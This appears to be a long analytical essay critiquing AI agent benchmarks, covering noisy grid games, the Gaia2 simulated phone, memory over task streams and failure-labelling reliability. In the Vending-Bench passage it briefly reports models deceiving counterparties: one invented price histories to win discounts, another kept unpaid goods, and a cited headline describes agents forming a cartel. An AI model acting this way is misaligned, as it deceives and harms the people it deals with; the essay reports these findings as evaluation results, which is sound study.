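| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% (37–63) | 28% (17–42) | 38% (26–52) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% (35–61) | 42% (29–56) | 32% (21–46) |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% (0–10) | 0% (0–7) | 0% (0–7) |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka write that all the leading models do worse as the grid grows, but two of the four did better on the largest grid than on the middle one. GPT-5 mini's success rate rose from 22% to 30% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 28% to 38%. Both increases are well within their margins of error of 17 and 18 points. The pooled success rates for all four models are less noisy, at 45%, 33% and 31.5% from the smallest grid to the largest. The drop of 13.5 points from smallest to largest has a margin of error of about 9 points, or somewhat more if the models played the same maps. There is no sign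 of a further drop between the two larger grids.

A larger grid changes several disturbances at once, so the results can't show which of them caused the drop. The outer cells are always walls, so the smallest grid has only 16 cells inside them, and an agent near the middle can see all 16. The largest has 64, and the window never shows more than 25 of them. The agent also has further to walk in a larger grid, so it meets more regime shifts and teleports.

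The largest grid gives no better evidence than the smaller ones that rankings are unstable. Its widest gap among the four leading models is 12 points, between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, with a margin of error of 18 points. Chance could therefore account for the changes in rank without Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's explanation that each model's strategy suits different conditions.

### Did the agents infer a goal of their own?

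GPT-5 mini won fewer games than GPT-5.2 on the two smaller grids, but its wins took fewer steps on all three grids. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka see this as a sign that some agents partly inferred that they should save steps and maximize their score, though neither goal was stated.

The prompt makes this less impressive. It tells the agent, "Your job is NOT just to finish", and warns that actions have costs. The agent also sees its energy, score and step count every turn. It isn't told to save steps, but it could easily infer that it should.

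The averages are misleading too, because they cover only the games each model won. A model that wins only on easy maps looks efficient, since easy maps need fewer steps. On the middle grid, GPT-5 mini's 11 wins took 32 steps on average and GPT-5.2's 20 wins took 51. If each loss counts as 200 steps, the paper's example limit, the order reverses: GPT-5 mini averages 163 steps and GPT-5.2 averages 140. The order also reverses on the smallest grid.

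It doesn't reverse on the largest grid, where GPT-5 mini won 15 games, averaging 42 steps, and GPT-5.2 won 13, averaging 85. GPT-5 mini may really play faster there. It scanned and measured more at the start than the other leading models, which could shorten the search even if it wasn't trying to save steps. Comparing the models only on maps that both won would be a fairer test of speed.

### Can noise help?

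In further experiments, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka switched off every disturbance except one and varied its strength. They report that moderate observation noise improved the results of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. This might happen if an agent that sees a doubtful cell looks around more carefully and finds a fragment it would otherwise have missed. But each point on their curves averages only five games. Three wins out of five is a success rate of 60%, with an interval from 23% to 88%, and even five wins out of five are compatible with a true rate of 57%.

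Even if noise made no difference and an agent always had a 60% chance of winning, two points on its curve would differ by 40 percentage points or more about a third of the time. A curve with several such points would usually have a peak somewhere, often in the middle. The research that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka cite in support is about noise inside a neural network's computations, which is different from misreading a map. The same doubt applies to their finding that GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when teleported every ten steps.

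The paper also reports that hidden cells often went with more wins, and suggests that these cells prompt agents to investigate more systematically. The map's design offers a simpler explanation. The default map contains two key fragments, but the agent needs three, so at least one has to come from a rule tile or a hidden cell. With two rule tiles and no hidden cells, even a perfect player would fail to get a third fragment a quarter of the time. More hidden cells mean more chances of finding one. The paper also cites GPT-5 mini's use of MEASURE as evidence of systematic probing, since it rose from zero to 2.6 times per game as hidden cells became more common. But the game offers MEASURE only when hidden cells are enabled, so GPT-5 mini could not have used it without them.

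A final analysis pooled all the games and used nine features of each map, such as its noise level, to predict whether a model would win. The predictions were right about 60% of the time. In the main experiment, always predicting a loss for the four leading models would have been right 63.5% of the time, although the pool also included the single-disturbance games, where wins may have been more common. The analysis treated the nine features separately, so detecting interactions would require adding products of features, such as noise times the share of hidden cells, and running many more games.

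The game combines disturbances without measuring how they interact. A more informative experiment would start with all the disturbances present and remove one at a time. If removing noise from the full game improved performance much more than adding noise alone reduced it, the other disturbances would be making the effect of noise worse.

### A simulated phone

Gaia2, a successor to the GAIA question set, puts agents in a much more familiar world. It runs on Agents Research Environments, a platform Meta's researchers introduced in *ARE* (2025). The agent works on a simulated phone with 12 applications, including email, chat, a calendar, shopping and cabs, and 101 tools for using them (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, *Gaia2*, 2026). The phone belongs to an invented person, whose messages, contacts and appointments total 400,000 to 800,000 tokens (the pieces of words a language model reads).

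Events occur on this phone while the agent works. In one scenario, the user wants her mother's streaming password, so the agent asks her mother for it in the chat application. The user then tells the agent to forward the password to her father as soon as it arrives. While the agent is searching the chats, the mother replies by email. The scaffold adds a notification to the model's input before its next step, and the agent should stop searching, open the email and forward the password.

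The simulated clock also runs while the model is thinking, so a slow answer can miss a deadline. When the agent decides to wait, the simulation jumps to the next event, so a scenario that covers hours can finish in minutes.

A grader compares each action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a list that human annotators prepared. Agents can look things up without penalty. The grader agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 trajectories, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone. The number of changes must also match the list, so an agent that books the wrong cab, cancels it and books the right one would presumably fail, even though it corrected its mistake.

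Annotators wrote 800 scenarios, divided into five groups called splits. The Execution split requires long chains of changes and Search requires long chains of lookups. Ambiguity contains unclear or impossible requests, Adaptability contains events that require a change of course, and Time contains deadlines. A sixth split, Noise, adds random tool failures, changes to how tools are called, and irrelevant events such as spam to 160 existing scenarios. (A seventh replaces the applications with other agents.) These are some of the original results:

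| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 69.2% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 40.4% | 0.0% | 35.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 62.1% | 60.6% | 27.3% | 42.1% | 8.5% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 57.7% | 18.1% | 17.5% | 7.3% | 20.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 34.2% | 36.0% | 8.3% | 24.0% | 0.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 31.9% | 26.2% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 13.1% |

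With 160 scenarios per split and three runs of each, the margin of error is at most about 4 points, or 8 if repeated runs of a scenario always end the same way. GPT-5 with high reasoning scored highest overall, at 42.1%.

The differences between the five original splits don't measure the effect of a disturbance, because each split has its own scenarios. GPT-5 may have scored lower on Ambiguity than on Execution partly because its underlying tasks were harder. The changes in Adaptability are also less surprising than the name suggests. In one example, the user asks the agent to update her calendar if a friend suggests another time or property, so the agent knows from the start what to watch for.

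These scores are old. In June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, which lists self-reported results, still had GPT-5 in first place, and its newest entry was from 30 September 2025. Researchers still use the scenarios. *OmnilingualGAIA2*, an August 2026 paper that extends the test to other languages, describes Execution, Search, Ambiguity and Adaptability as the splits that leading agents are furthest from saturating, even in English. If that is right, the order of difficulty has reversed, because a year earlier Execution and Search had the highest scores and Time had by far the lowest.

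### When careful thinking misses the deadline

The clearest interaction in Gaia2 is between reasoning and deadlines. Froger and colleagues reran the Time split with the clock stopped while the model reasoned. GPT-5's score with high reasoning rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's score without extended thinking rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore do about a third of these tasks, but too slowly to meet the deadlines. With the clock running, it scored higher with minimal reasoning (5.2%) than with high reasoning, although high reasoning more than doubled its success on the Execution split.

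Deadlines could also make other disturbances more harmful, because repeating a search and asking the customer a question both take time. Under a deadline, an agent that handles noise or missing information well could do worse than one that guesses. A test that adds noise without a deadline would miss this effect.

Froger and colleagues don't report a matching clean score for the Noise split, but a rough one can be worked out. The split's 160 scenarios come from a smaller version of Gaia2. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) uses 128 scenarios from that version, 32 in each category, which suggests that the smaller version contains 32 from each of the five original splits. If so, the average score over those five splits is a reasonable baseline. GPT-5 with high reasoning averages 48.2% on them and scores 35.4% under noise, a retention ratio of 0.73. The ratio is 0.78 for Claude 4 Sonnet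 with thinking and 0.91 for Kimi K2. These ratios are estimates, since the smaller version may be easier or harder than the full one.

### Small worlds and realistic ones

In a small artificial world, the tester knows every rule and probability. She can switch any disturbance on or off, leave the rest unchanged, and in principle calculate how often a perfect player would win. The grid game is therefore better for measuring how disturbances interact, provided she runs enough games. But success there may not carry over to other work. General knowledge can help an agent make sense of a muddled customer request, but knowing about airlines or email doesn't help it guess what a rule tile does.

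Results from the simulated phone apply more directly to the work people want agents to do. Froger and colleagues report that an average human annotator can solve every task, so impossible tasks don't explain the failures. However, nobody can calculate the best possible score on a phone with half a million tokens of messages, and it is harder to change one thing without affecting others.

Qwen3-235B is the only model included in both tests, which may have used different versions of it. It won one of 150 grid games but completed 23% of Gaia2's Execution scenarios and 11% of its Noise scenarios. With only one shared model, we can't tell whether agents that do well in one test also do well in the other.

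Froger and colleagues tried scenarios that combined three or more capabilities, but dropped them because the tasks felt unnatural and didn't clearly show what an agent could do. That is a good reason to avoid contrived tasks, but it doesn't rule out combining disturbances in pairs. Their noise can be added to an existing scenario without new annotations, because the grader checks changes to the phone, not the steps the agent took. The Noise split probably already includes ambiguous requests with faulty tools. Reporting results separately for ambiguous and clear requests, each run with and without tool faults, would fill in a two-by-two table like the airline's.

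## Does an agent improve or decline over a long run of tasks?

An airline agent that works for a year serves thousands of customers. What it learns from one customer could help it serve the next, but wrong or outdated lessons can also accumulate. Recovering from one disturbance, or relearning one changed rule, takes a few tasks. Whether the agent improves or declines over the whole year is a separate question, and depends partly on where it stores what it learns.

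### Where experience is stored

*Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of adaptation methods, distinguishes further training, which changes the model's weights, from memories and skill libraries kept outside the model. An agent can also adapt to what it has just read, without storing anything.

| Place | How long it lasts | Airline example | Tests that measure it |
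|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | Until the episode ends or the scaffold trims the record | The agent has just read an error about the renamed field | AdaExploreBench, ARC-AGI-3 |
| Memory or skill library | Until something overwrites or deletes it | A note with the new field name, which the scaffold loads tomorrow | AgentStream, EvoArena |
| Model's weights | Until the next training | The model has learned the new name in training | None of these |

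Vending-Bench, a simulated business, combines the first two because its agents keep notes during a single very long episode. Chen and colleagues did change their models' weights by training them with noise, but this training ended before testing began.

Jiang and colleagues count an updated memory as an adapted tool, not an adapted agent, because the model stays the same. An airline, for example, can replace its model and keep the memory. Training the model on new tasks also risks damaging abilities it already had. *EvoMemBench* (2026) divides memory tests further, by whether the agent stores facts or ways of doing things, and finds that each earlier test covers only some of the combinations.

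### Four measures of learning

Researchers who train neural networks on one task after another have long had to measure forgetting. David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato proposed three widely used measures in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017). Let $R_{i,j}$ be the agent's success rate on task type $j$ after it has worked through types 1 to $i$, and let $b_j$ be its success rate on type $j$ before it has worked through any types. The paper measures $b_j$ on an untrained network. For a language-model agent, the natural equivalent is the same agent with an empty memory.

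Suppose an airline agent handles 100 flight changes, then 100 refunds, then 100 baggage claims, with these invented results:

| Tested after | Changes | Refunds | Baggage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Changes | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Refunds | 70% | 75% | 40% |
| Baggage | 60% | 70% | 65% |

Average performance is the mean of the last row. With $T$ task types,

$$\text{ACC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}R_{T,j}=\frac{60+70+65}{3}=65\%$$

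Backward transfer compares each score at the end with the score just after the agent had practised that type:

$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\right)=\frac{(60-80)+(70-75)}{2}=-12.5\text{ points}$$

It is negative because the agent has forgotten part of what it knew about changes and refunds. Forward transfer measures how much earlier work helps with a type the agent hasn't practised yet:

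$$\text{FWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(R_{j-1,j}-b_j\right)=\frac{(50-40)+(40-30)}{2}=10\text{ points}$$

An agent that learns nothing scores zero on both transfer measures, so those measures mean little without average performance. The tester must also freeze the agent's memory during each round of tests, or the agent will learn from the tests.

None of these three numbers shows how quickly the agent learned. The area under the learning curve does. Divided by the number of tasks $N$, it is the average success rate over the whole stream:

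$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}s_n$$

where $s_n$ is the probability of success on the $n$th task. Suppose two agents both climb steadily from 40% to 70% during a stream of 50 tasks, one over the first 10 tasks and the other over the first 40. Their areas are about 67% and 58%, so the faster learner serves four or five more customers.

An agent's scores may rise over a run because the later tasks are easier, even if the agent isn't learning. Running a control agent without memory on the same tasks shows how much of the rise comes from the tasks. Testers also need to try several task orders. With only one, they can't tell whether an agent has a good memory or happened to get the most instructive tasks first. *Evo-Memory* (2025), an earlier test of memory over a stream of tasks, therefore scores how stable an agent's performance is when the order changes.

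### AgentStream

*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, August 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It uses 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks: AppWorld (work across several apps), BFCL (function calls), BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed set of documents), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and the telecom part of tau2-bench. The 300 tasks are arranged in three ways. In the isolated stream, the agent starts each benchmark with an empty memory. In the sequential stream, it works through one benchmark after another and keeps what it has stored. In the interleaved stream, all 300 tasks are in random order.

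After each task, the agent reviews its own record and updates its store. Nobody tells it whether it succeeded, so it can draw a confident lesson from a failure that it took for a success. Yan and colleagues tested five methods, which differ in what the agent may change. The table gives the gain over the same model without memory, in percentage points, averaged over three models and three task orders:

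| Method | What the agent changes | Isolated | Sequential | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Its prompt, as a growing list of advice | +2.3 | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| A-Mem | A memory of linked notes | +1.9 | +1.7 | +2.2 |
| ReasoningBank | A memory of general strategies | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| AutoSkill | A library of skills | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Harness | Prompt, skills and memory together | +1.9 | −0.9 | +1.0 |

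These figures are the area under the learning curve minus that of the control. A-Mem was the only method to gain more than a point in every kind of stream, though with GPT-5.4 it raised the cost per task to almost six times the baseline.

ACE had the largest swing. Yan and colleagues explain that ACE puts all its advice into the prompt, so the prompt still contains advice on software repairs when the agent is helping a telecom customer. A-Mem, ReasoningBank and AutoSkill retrieve only entries that seem relevant. The size of the prompt may also matter. In the interleaved stream, Claude Opus 4.7 collected 1,251 pieces of advice, GPT-5.4 collected 552 and Gemini 3.1 Pro collected 209, and Gemini was the only model that ACE still helped in that stream.

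Memory raised Gemini's average score by 2.4 points and Claude's by 1.2, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.6. Yan and colleagues conclude that a model must be capable enough to benefit, because a weak one fills its memory with lessons from failures. Their own results count against this explanation. GPT-5.4 ranks as the weakest model largely because it answered only one of the 50 exam questions, and without memory it beat Gemini on three of the six benchmarks. If lessons from failures don't help, memory should have helped GPT-5.4 least on that exam, but every method raised its score there in every stream. Every method lowered its score in every stream on AppWorld, where it was the best of the three models without memory.

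### How much of the gain is noise?

The no-memory scores are identical for all three task orders, so Yan and colleagues apparently ran the control only once. If that run scored low by chance, every memory method looks better than it is. About three quarters of Gemini's gain from memory comes from BrowseComp-Plus, where it found 17 of 50 answers without memory and about 22 with it. A second control run could confirm that difference or shrink it considerably.

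The AppWorld scores show how much results can vary by chance. AppWorld comes first in the sequential stream, so the agent starts it with an empty memory and gets its tasks in the same order as in the isolated stream. The two streams' AppWorld scores should therefore differ only by chance. They differed by as much as 7 points for a single task order, and the isolated stream averaged 0.5 points higher. Across all six benchmarks, the isolated stream led the sequential one by 0.6 points, which Yan and colleagues present as a real advantage. Their finding that interleaved streams beat sequential ones rests on 10 of 15 comparisons. If neither type of stream were better, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 30% of the time.

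Some differences between task orders are far too large to be noise of this kind. With A-Mem in the isolated stream, GPT-5.4 completed 12% of the telecom tasks in one order, 54% in another and 84% in the third, compared with 50% without memory. A single lesson stored early could help or hurt the agent on most of the later tasks, depending on whether the lesson is right. But each order had only one run, so the difference may come from the order itself or from luck in which lessons the agent wrote down. Running each order several times would help separate these explanations. An average gain of 2 points is of little use to an airline if its own agent might complete only 12% of its tasks.

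### A year with a vending machine

In AgentStream, the agent starts every task with a new record and keeps only its stored lessons from earlier tasks. A single Vending-Bench episode covers months of simulated business, so an early mistake stays in both the record and the accounts.

The first version of *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested models that are now old, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini. Those two made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or went into long, irrelevant "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection with when the model's context window filled up, so running out of space for the record probably wasn't the main cause.

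Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives the agent $500 and a vending machine to run in San Francisco for one simulated year. The agent finds suppliers online, orders by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Suppliers may quote absurd prices, deliver late or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The scaffold provides notes and reminders. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance.

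These are some of the average balances from September 2026, including those in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,200 |
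| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,400 |

Each average covers only five or six runs. The leaderboard lists a margin of plus or minus $2,094 for Claude Opus 5, so its lead over Opus 5.5 may be due to chance.

The leading models no longer seem to break down over a long run. Andon Labs reports that they use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline. Some earlier failures came from poor judgement rather than poor memory. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on GPT-5.1, which paid a supplier before the order was specified and then learned that the supplier had gone out of business. Models also still get details wrong. In its September post, Andon Labs says that they "misremember prices all the time", so it counts a false price as a lie only if the agent had the true one in front of it or clearly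 made the figure up.

The final balance is a poor measure of whether an agent declined, because it also depends on business skill. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. Astra made about a quarter of that, but an agent that followed a mediocre plan perfectly for 12 months would also earn far less than the estimate. Dishonesty can also raise the balance. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to get discounts, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for.

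A better test would be to copy the whole business at the end of the ninth month, including its money, stock, suppliers and notes, and give the copy to a fresh agent that hasn't read the earlier messages. If the fresh agent earns more over the last three months than the original agent, the long message history is hurting the original agent's performance. Comparing the original agent's first and last months would not show this, because sales also vary with the season and the weather.

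### Old notes that are still true

Suppose the airline raises its change fee from $50 to $75, but only for tickets sold after 1 June. An agent that keeps its old note will undercharge customers with newer tickets, while one that replaces the note will overcharge customers with older tickets. In *EvoArena*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) call the second problem state collapse, where the memory holds only the latest version and the agent has lost both the earlier rule and the reason it applied.

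Their remedy, EvoMem, works like the version history of a document. The agent's usual memory stays as it is, but whenever an update revises or overwrites something, EvoMem adds a "patch" to a permanent list:

$$p_t=(\tau_t,\,C_t^-,\,C_t^+,\,r_t,\,z_t,\,e_t)$$

A patch records the time of the change, the old and new text, the reason, a short summary and the evidence. When a new task arrives, the agent reads the relevant parts of its current memory and the most relevant patches. The airline agent would see the $75 fee and a patch recording that the $50 fee still applies to tickets from before June.

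Xu and colleagues tested this in three settings. The first has 89 command-line tasks, each in four or five successive versions. In one task, the agent must always publish a web page on the same port, while the deployment method, folder, permissions and branch rules change. The second has 50 chains of changes to real software. After each step, the agent receives the correct code instead of its own, so its mistakes don't accumulate. The third has 505 multiple-choice questions about people whose preferences shift over conversations of about 600 messages, such as a hiker who gives up steep trails after an injury and later returns to gentle ones.

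These are averages over eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Setting | Single tasks | With EvoMem | Chains | With EvoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 43.6% | 46.0% | 21.5% | 27.6% |
| Software | 27.9% | 28.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Preferences | 47.3% | 49.0% | 40.0% | 43.2% |

For software, the chain score is the share of a chain completed before the first failure. In the other two settings, a chain counts only if the agent gets every task in it right. Xu and colleagues take the low chain scores as a sign that agents become unreliable as their environment changes. But requiring five successes in a row, as pass^k does when k is five, lowers a score even when nothing changes. Running the original version of each task five times would show how much of the drop the changes caused.

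The command-line result also doesn't show that a history of changes is useful. Terminus 2, the agent in that setting, normally has no memory between tasks, so EvoMem gave it a memory and a history at the same time. Its low scores without EvoMem can't be the result of stale notes, because it had none.

The preference questions are a cleaner test, because A-Mem, the agent used there, already had a memory and EvoMem added only the patches. Seven of the eight models improved, and the average gain across all eight was 1.7 points. One analysis suggests that the gain was small because these agents find it easier to keep old facts than to work out which ones still apply. The ordinary memory already contained all the evidence needed for 72.5% of the questions, but the agent answered only 40.5% correctly, when guessing would give 25%. For questions about how a preference had developed, the memory held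 complete evidence for 92%, and the agent answered 47% correctly.

### Learning or repetition?

Memory can also raise an agent's scores because later tasks repeat earlier ones. This may happen in the command-line chains, since each chain is one task with small changes. The software chains contain 493 steps but only 145 different changes to the code, so an agent that carried its memory from one chain to the next would meet many tasks again.

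Xu and colleagues tried to show that agents use the recorded changes. On command-line tasks where terms from a patch reappeared in the agent's reasoning or commands, EvoMem raised success from 80.6% to 88.9%, compared with a gain of 2.6 points on other tasks. However, those percentages fit 29 and 32 successes out of 36, so the larger gain may come from as few as three tasks. The tasks in this group were also unusually easy, and the agent completed most of them without any memory. Where EvoMem retrieved no example of an earlier change, success still rose by 3.1 points, so something else in the memory must have helped, perhaps a solution to a nearly identical task.

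AgentStream allows a rough check on whether lessons carry over to different kinds of work. In the sequential stream, the agent reaches the telecom tasks last, after 250 tasks of other kinds. In the isolated stream, it starts them with an empty memory. If the earlier tasks taught it anything general, it should do better on the telecom tasks in the sequential stream. Over the 15 combinations of model and method, it did 1.2 points worse on average, with differences from −18 to +13. The results show no sign that lessons carried over from one benchmark to another, so any gains from memory probably came from tasks of the same kind.

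That doesn't make the gains worthless. Airline customers do ask for similar things, and an agent that remembers how the booking system works has learned something useful. The trouble is that an agent that copies the nearest old record would do equally well until a case that looks the same needs a different answer. Suppose the agent has found out by trial and error that changes on the day of departure need a special function. After the stream, the tester freezes its memory and gives it four new requests:

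| New request | Agent that copies the nearest record | Agent that learned the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer makes the same request for today | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Almost the same words, but for a flight next week | Uses the special function and fails | Succeeds |
| A family at the airport wants to leave earlier today, in quite different words | Gets no help from memory | Succeeds |
| A passenger has lost a suitcase | Gets no help from memory | Gets no help from memory |

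Only the second and third requests distinguish the two agents, and an ordinary stream of tasks may contain few like them. An agent without memory should attempt all four requests as a control, to show which ones can be completed without memory.

An easier control to run is an agent that only looks up old records. *Evo-Memory* includes a similar baseline, ExpRecent, which keeps condensed records of recent tasks. If a method that distils strategies or writes its own skills can't beat simple lookup on the same stream, its gains are not evidence of anything beyond reuse. If it beats lookup mainly on requests unlike anything in its memory, the agent has probably adapted.

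## How are failures sorted into types, and can the labels be trusted?

Two airline agents with the same success rate may need different repairs if, for example, one accepts tool results without checking them and the other keeps forgetting the customer's price limit. Testers therefore read trajectories and sort the failures using a list of types called a taxonomy.

### Three labels for one failure

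Suppose the customer again wants an afternoon flight on 14 May, and the episode goes like this:

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent requests the flights for 14 May |
| 2 | The tool returns four of the six, all in the morning |
| 3 | The agent concludes that no afternoon flight exists |
| 4 | It books the last morning flight without asking her |
| 5 | The confirmation shows an 11:40 departure |
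| 6 | The agent tells her that it has changed her ticket |

The disturbance is a shortened tool reply. The first decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have made the episode succeed. Here it comes at step 3, where the agent accepts the list without searching again. The visible outcome is a ticket for the wrong flight.

None of these labels determines the others. An agent that guesses a missing date can also book the wrong flight, and an agent that trusts the shortened list may book nothing. The tester knows the disturbance because she introduced it, and a program can check the outcome in the airline's database. Only the error has to be interpreted, and it is the label developers most need to repair the agent.

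Published taxonomies often mix the problem the agent faced, the agent's mistake and the outcome, or leave one of them out. Ao and colleagues have five labels for tool failures, seven for flawed instructions and three for outcomes, but none for what the agent did wrong. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), which presents a taxonomy for agent trajectories, puts rate limits, which a service imposes on the agent, in the same list as choosing the wrong tool.

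Pan and colleagues sort failures by whether they arise in a component, in the agent's working loop, in the agent's conduct, or in the network and governance around it. They accept that one incident may span several levels. For example, if a component returns a shortened list and the agent accepts it without checking, the shortened list would be a component failure and accepting it would be a loop failure. The counts for each level can therefore add up to more than the number of incidents.

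### How Cemri and colleagues built MAST

The best-known taxonomy of this kind is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. It covers teams of agents with separate roles, such as a programmer and a reviewer, that pass messages to each other. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, derived it from 150 trajectories with a method from the social sciences called grounded theory. Instead of starting with a list of types, they described each problem they saw, compared the descriptions across trajectories and merged similar ones, until new trajectories stopped producing new types. This left 14 failure modes in three categories:

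| Category | Examples of modes | A case |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop | A team writes a word game with a fixed word list, although the user ruled that out |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information, ignoring another agent, not asking for clarification | One agent learns that a login needs a phone number but doesn't tell the agent in charge |
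| Task verification | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly | A reviewer confirms that a chess program compiles but never tests it against the rules of chess |

Most of these modes describe errors, but not always the first error in a trajectory. In the chess program, an earlier mistake caused the bug, and the reviewer's weak check let it through. When a failure gets a label from the third category, there is often an unlabelled cause earlier in the trajectory.

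### Agreement beyond chance

If two people read the same trajectory and choose different labels, at least one label is unreliable. Simple agreement overstates reliability, because people will often agree by chance on a mode that is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Suppose two annotators read 100 trajectories and decide whether the agent failed to check a tool result. The first finds this error in 20 trajectories and the second in 30. They agree on 15 trajectories that have it and 65 that don't, so their observed agreement, $p_o$, is 0.80. If they had labelled at random at the same rates, both would have said yes in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of trajectories and no in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.62. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62),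 or 0.47, which means they achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Cemri and colleagues report very high agreement between annotators for MAST, with a kappa of 0.88. But this figure comes from three annotators and 15 trajectories, and they refined the definitions together as they worked. People who have only the written definitions might agree less.

A language model then labelled a much larger set of more than 1,600 trajectories. Its accuracy against human labels was 94%, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply chance agreement of about 0.74, which would arise if the model and the humans each found a given failure mode in about 15% of cases. The 94% is then less impressive, because a program that always answered "absent" would be right about 85% of the time.

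How closely annotators agree varies widely with what they are asked to judge. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people judged only whether the agent or the task was at fault in failed software repairs, and reached a kappa of 0.93. The best automated judge, GPT-5.2 Codex with permission to run the code, reached 0.83. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether cooperating agents had grounded their exchange in shared facts, and reached only 0.40 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several language models the same inputs and definitions, and the models still assigned different causes.

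### Can a language model find the error?

Reading trajectories by hand is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can read them instead. One such test, TRAIL, has 148 trajectories from a team of o3-mini agents answering GAIA questions and a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent repairing software. Four annotators with debugging experience marked 841 errors, an average of 5.68 per trajectory, and sorted them into reasoning errors, execution errors, and planning and coordination errors. In one error, the agent said it would call a search agent, but its code only printed the request on the screen.

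The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% for getting both the category and the location right. The TRAIL task is to find all the errors, including harmless ones, so this score doesn't measure how often the model would miss the cause of a failure. Deshpande and colleagues had also added output limits and other constraints to the software agent's instructions to provoke more mistakes.

Who&When, also from 2025, tests only whether a method can find the cause of a failure. It has 184 failures from 127 agent teams, and human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. The best method, using models of the GPT-4o generation, identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Identifying the agent is easier because one agent may take many steps.

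Newer models have improved on this less than one might expect. In *ReCast* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash checked trajectories step by step and found the labelled step in roughly 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and on which part of Who&When or TraceElephant, a similar collection, was used. These are not the strongest models of 2026, and debatable labels may explain some of the low accuracy.

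Researchers can get undisputed labels by causing the error themselves. Each of the 12,326 failed trajectories in *Who&When Pro* exactly replays a successful one until a chosen step, where the researchers inject a mistake. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) checked 311 of these, from an agent that plays a household text game. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the injected step in 56% to 59% of cases. A simple classifier that scored the words of each step, without seeing the task or any other step, found it in all 311.

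The injection left traces in the wording of the faulty steps and in what followed them. In 310 of the 311 trajectories, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. The models not trained on the labels lost at most 9 points, so their scores of 56% to 59% probably reflect some real understanding of the error.

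On another collection, AFTraj, a similar word classifier and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3%. The classifier found 66% of injected errors and 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. The classifier would therefore score higher than GPT-4.1 if more of the errors were injected, and lower if fewer were. Injecting an error makes its label certain, but the resulting failure may not resemble the ones a developer has to diagnose.

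### Why the first error is hard to identify

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that in a long trajectory, the harm from a mistake may show only many steps later, because agents often continue without any error message. The morning booking looks normal at step 4. Someone who reads backwards from the complaint will find the booking first and may never question the list.

Reading forwards can instead lead an annotator to blame a mistake that did no lasting harm. Suppose the airline agent had first searched for flights on 15 May, noticed the error, and searched again for 14 May. The first search would be the earliest mistake in the record, but the agent corrected it. The annotator has to work out which mistakes were later repaired, and TRAIL's average of more than five errors per trajectory suggests that there can be many to check.

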